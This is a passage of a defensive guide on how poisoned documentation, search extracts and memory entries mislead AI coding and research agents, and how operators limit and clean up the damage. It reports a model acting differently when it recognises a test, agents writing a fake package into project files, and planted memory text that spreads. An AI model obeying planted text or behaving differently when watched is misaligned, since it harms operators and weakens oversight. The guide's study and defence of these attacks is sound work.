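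These tests only partly cover reference pages. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved most in coding, computer use and browser use. Another Anthropic system card has headings for the same three settings, but none for documentation, wikis or package pages. A coding agent reads documentation and a browser agent may read a wiki, but the tests are about planted instructions that go against what the user wants. An install command in the payment company's documentation looks like part of the user's task, and a false statement isn't an instruction. Opus 5's scores therefore don't show whether it would have recorded Shmueli's fake package in CLAUDE.md.

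They also don't apply to OpenAI's GPT-6 or Google's Gemini 4. Models from different companies can differ greatly, and success rates from different companies' tests can't be compared. The operator should look up the card for the exact model in use. For example, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in Anthropic's card from November.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during audits of its behaviour, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. The audits were not prompt injection tests,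 but the finding is a good reason to test an agent with its ordinary tasks in a realistic project.

### What screening misses

Many operators also screen pages before the agent reads them. One common method measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model. It works against older attacks that used strings of garbled characters, but Zhang and colleagues found it did poorly against their short recommendations for invented products.

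Three detectors of this kind scored 0.675, 0.650 and 0.615 at distinguishing 300 poisoned search extracts from 300 clean ones of the same length. The score is the probability that a detector will rank a random poisoned extract as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The detectors reached these scores only by treating fluent text as suspicious. The poisoned extracts were more fluent than real forum posts, so a filter that targeted awkward text would have removed mostly genuine posts and kept the planted ones.

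An operator can instead use a language model to judge each extract. For the three research agents in the study, this would have increased model calls by 33% to 61%, or by 7% to 11% if it covered only user-generated pages. The study did not measure how many planted texts it would have caught. OpenAI says such filters usually miss fully developed attacks.

Checking the agent's finished report did not work either. A poisoned report was very similar to the clean report on the same question, and more similar than clean reports on related questions were to each other. That comparison favours the attacker, because reports on the same question should be more alike anyway. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have given a fairer baseline. But the planted text changes only a small part of the report, so an overall similarity score would probably miss it even with that baseline.

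*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on text intended to enter an agent's long-term memory. The best one caught 67.67% of the malicious texts and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. It caught 84% of the malicious texts with obvious signs, such as a direct command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Adapting the detector to this type of attack made it slightly worse.

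### Claims that an agent cannot check

Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied how agents decide whether to believe a technical claim in *Poisoned Playbooks*. Their agents worked on security exercises and real software flaws using published explanations, one of which contained a false claim. The researchers recorded whether the agent based its plan on that claim.

The agents rejected claims they could check against the files in front of them. When the files did not settle a claim, the outcome sometimes depended on what the model already knew. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rejected a false claim about the Redis database that an earlier model had accepted. But the agents consistently accepted claims about how an outside component behaves when it runs if neither the files nor the model's training could contradict them.

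The tests on real flaws followed the same pattern. Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three well-known flaws but accepted all seven false claims about how software behaved when its flaws had become public after the model's training ended. None of the agents in the study tried to verify such a claim by checking the exact version of the software or running an experiment.

The evidence doesn't support such a clean split. The researchers assigned claims to categories partly by whether the models had accepted them, so the perfect results within each category are not an independent test of the theory. In some tests, they also withheld correct explanations that the agent might have found. The result is most relevant to new or obscure subjects, where one page may be the only source.

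A page in the shop's documentation might falsely state that the payment service automatically blocks duplicate charges. The agent cannot check this from the shop's own code. It could test the claim by submitting the same payment twice in test mode, but it may not think to do so unless its instructions require it.

It can help to tell an agent to separate the claims it can verify from those it can't. When Park and colleagues tried this in five exercises, the agents went from always accepting the false claim to almost never accepting it, though these exercises included source code the agents could fall back on. Looking up several sources also helped, but only if at least one of them was correct. The researchers recommend that if a plan depends mainly on an unverifiable claim, the agent should wait for more evidence or refer the plan to a person.

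### Limits that work even if the model is fooled

According to OpenAI, an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A poisoned reference page provides the influence, and an operator can rarely rule one out. Limiting the agent's abilities protects the operator whether or not the model detects the attack. OpenAI compares this to customer service, where a company expects some customers to deceive its staff, so its software caps refunds.

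One way to limit the damage is to separate reading from acting. One agent can only read the page and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as a package's name and version. Ordinary software checks the form, and a second agent with access to a command line receives only those fields. The form has no field for a planted command to send a file somewhere. NVIDIA similarly prefers fixed workflows to agents that can carry out any plan they come up with.

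Operators can also keep secrets out of the agent's reach. The shop's coding agent can do most of its work with the test-mode payment key. The live key stays on another machine, where a person installs the finished code after reviewing it.

Restrictions on outgoing connections should cover every program on the agent's machine, because a package the agent installs can open its own connections. For agents that must work without supervision, NVIDIA recommends a separate virtual machine with limited access to the network and to company data. It considers containers, which developers often use instead, less effective. OpenAI's check on web addresses, described earlier, is a narrower safeguard against leaks.

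Finally, the operator can require approval for new dependencies, while letting the agent install anything already in the lockfile. This rule has to cover file edits as well as install commands. In Shmueli's experiment, the agents wrote the fake package into the project's list of required packages. If the package had been malicious, its code would have run when a developer later installed the listed packages. Changes to CLAUDE.md and similar files should need approval for the same reason.

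| Limit | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reading from acting | The reading agent passes on a false package name or an unsafe setting | The acting agent can't look up an unexpected error by itself |
| Keep secrets out of reach | The agent writes unsafe code that later handles real secrets | A person has to install the code and investigate faults that appear only with live payments |
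| Restrict outgoing connections | Data leaves through an approved site, such as a code-hosting service | Tasks fail when they need an unlisted site, and somebody has to maintain the list |
| Require approval for new dependencies | A person approves a plausible name without checking it | Requests interrupt people, who may stop reading them if there are too many |

### The case for relying on better models

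Limits on an agent make every task slower or harder, even though few tasks will involve a poisoned page. A better model may cost more to run, but it doesn't restrict the agent. It can also be much harder to fool. In Shmueli's experiment, Haiku added the fake package in every run and Opus never did. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because it has trained the model to refuse them.

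Permission limits can't stop a research agent from writing false sentences. A better model may be the only protection that helps while the agent is writing, because a more knowledgeable model might doubt what the page says.

The argument is weaker when a single failure does serious harm. If a model resists a planted instruction in 99% of readings, an agent that reads the page 100 times has about a 63% chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming the readings are independent. Even a more intelligent model can't determine how an outside server behaves if its only evidence is a poisoned page. Despite its hopes for future models, OpenAI acknowledges that strong resistance isn't always feasible or cost-effective. It advises companies to give an agent the same controls they would want for a human in the same job.

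The shop's owner should therefore use a strong model but keep the limits that take little work: the test-mode key, restricted connections and approval for new dependencies. Splitting the coding agent in two would take more work, and the owner could reasonably skip that while the agent has no access to live payments. The research agent can't run commands, so for its reports, model quality and the choice of sources matter more than permissions.

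### Cleaning up after an agent reads a poisoned page

As soon as the operator learns of a poisoned page, it should pause the agents that might have read it and block the page. The clean-up then has five steps:

1. Find every run that read the page. The operator should search the logs for the page's address, the hash of the poisoned version and a distinctive phrase from it, because a search extract or documentation server may have delivered the same text from another address. For each run, it should list the files the agent changed, the packages it installed and the connections it opened.
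2. Clear the caches, including stored pages, saved replies from documentation servers and downloaded packages. One copy of each poisoned item should go somewhere that no agent can read, as evidence.
3. Inspect instruction files and the agent's memory for anything that came from the page.
4. Replace exposed credentials. The operator should cancel the old ones as soon as it finds an affected run, but issue new ones only after the first three steps. Otherwise, an agent that still has the planted instruction could give away the new ones too.
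5. Notify the page's owner.

If an affected run installed a malicious package, rebuilding the machine from a clean copy is safer than just deleting the package, because the package's code may have made other changes.

For the third step, the operator should compare every instruction file with its version from before the first affected run. These files include CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, and settings that start commands automatically. The search should also cover folders outside projects. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026) describes an October case in which the company Forever Security found a planted AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained instructions for a coding agent to install a malicious npm package. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it could not determine how the file got there.

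Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) describes a program that saves time by recording a hash for each instruction file and examining only files that are new or have changed. It checks those files for warning signs, such as commands that download and run a script. Workloft tested the program on 116 real files and 10 harmful ones that the company had written itself. The program caught all 10 harmful files and wrongly flagged 3 of the real ones.

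Applied in reverse, the upper-bound calculation shows that catching 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. Workloft also modelled its test files on attacks it already knew about. The rule that Shmueli's guides added to CLAUDE.md looked like an ordinary project requirement, so a search for warning signs might miss it. A person should therefore read every change after an incident.

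Memory is harder to clean because agents rewrite and copy what they store. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of separate tasks and added malicious text to a single tool result during the first task. They tested five memory systems. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of sequences, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tuned the malicious text for each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%.

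The text also spread to other memory entries. In 18% to 40% of the later tasks in which an agent retrieved poisoned memories, at least one of those memories had become poisoned after the first task, so deleting the original entry would not have removed it. The text had less effect when the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. It then had no later effect in one system, Letta, but still affected 13% to 45% of the sequences in the other four.

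The risk also depends on how freely an agent uses its memory. Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running the same model. OpenClaw stored the malicious text in 34% of cases on average, and the stored text influenced a later session in 17% of those. For Hermes, the figures were 67% and 65%. Hermes stores information more readily and loads its memory at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to.

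The safest way to clean an agent's memory is therefore to restore a copy from before the first affected run. This deletes anything useful the agent has learned since, so frequent backups reduce the loss. Without a backup, the operator should delete every entry from the affected runs, then check newer entries for anything based on the deleted ones. This is much easier if the software records where each entry came from, as Dash and colleagues recommend.

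When replacing credentials, the operator should treat everything the agent could read during an affected run as exposed, because the agent's log may not show a leak if a package sent the data itself. For the shop, the exposed credentials might be the test-mode payment key and the code repository login. Replacing both would take a few minutes, whereas exposure of a live payment key or customer records could have meant weeks of work.

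The report to the page's owner should include the saved copy, its hash and the times when the agent received it. The operator should find the contact address somewhere other than the poisoned page, because an attacker who controls the page may have changed it. Some projects have no suitable contact. When Shmueli examined Context Hub, it had no published way to report a security problem privately, and a detailed public report from 12 March had received no public reply. In such cases, the operator can alert the hosting platform or package registry.

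The operator should also warn colleagues who copied an affected project and anyone who received a report based on the page, because their copies will still contain the false information after the owner repairs the original.
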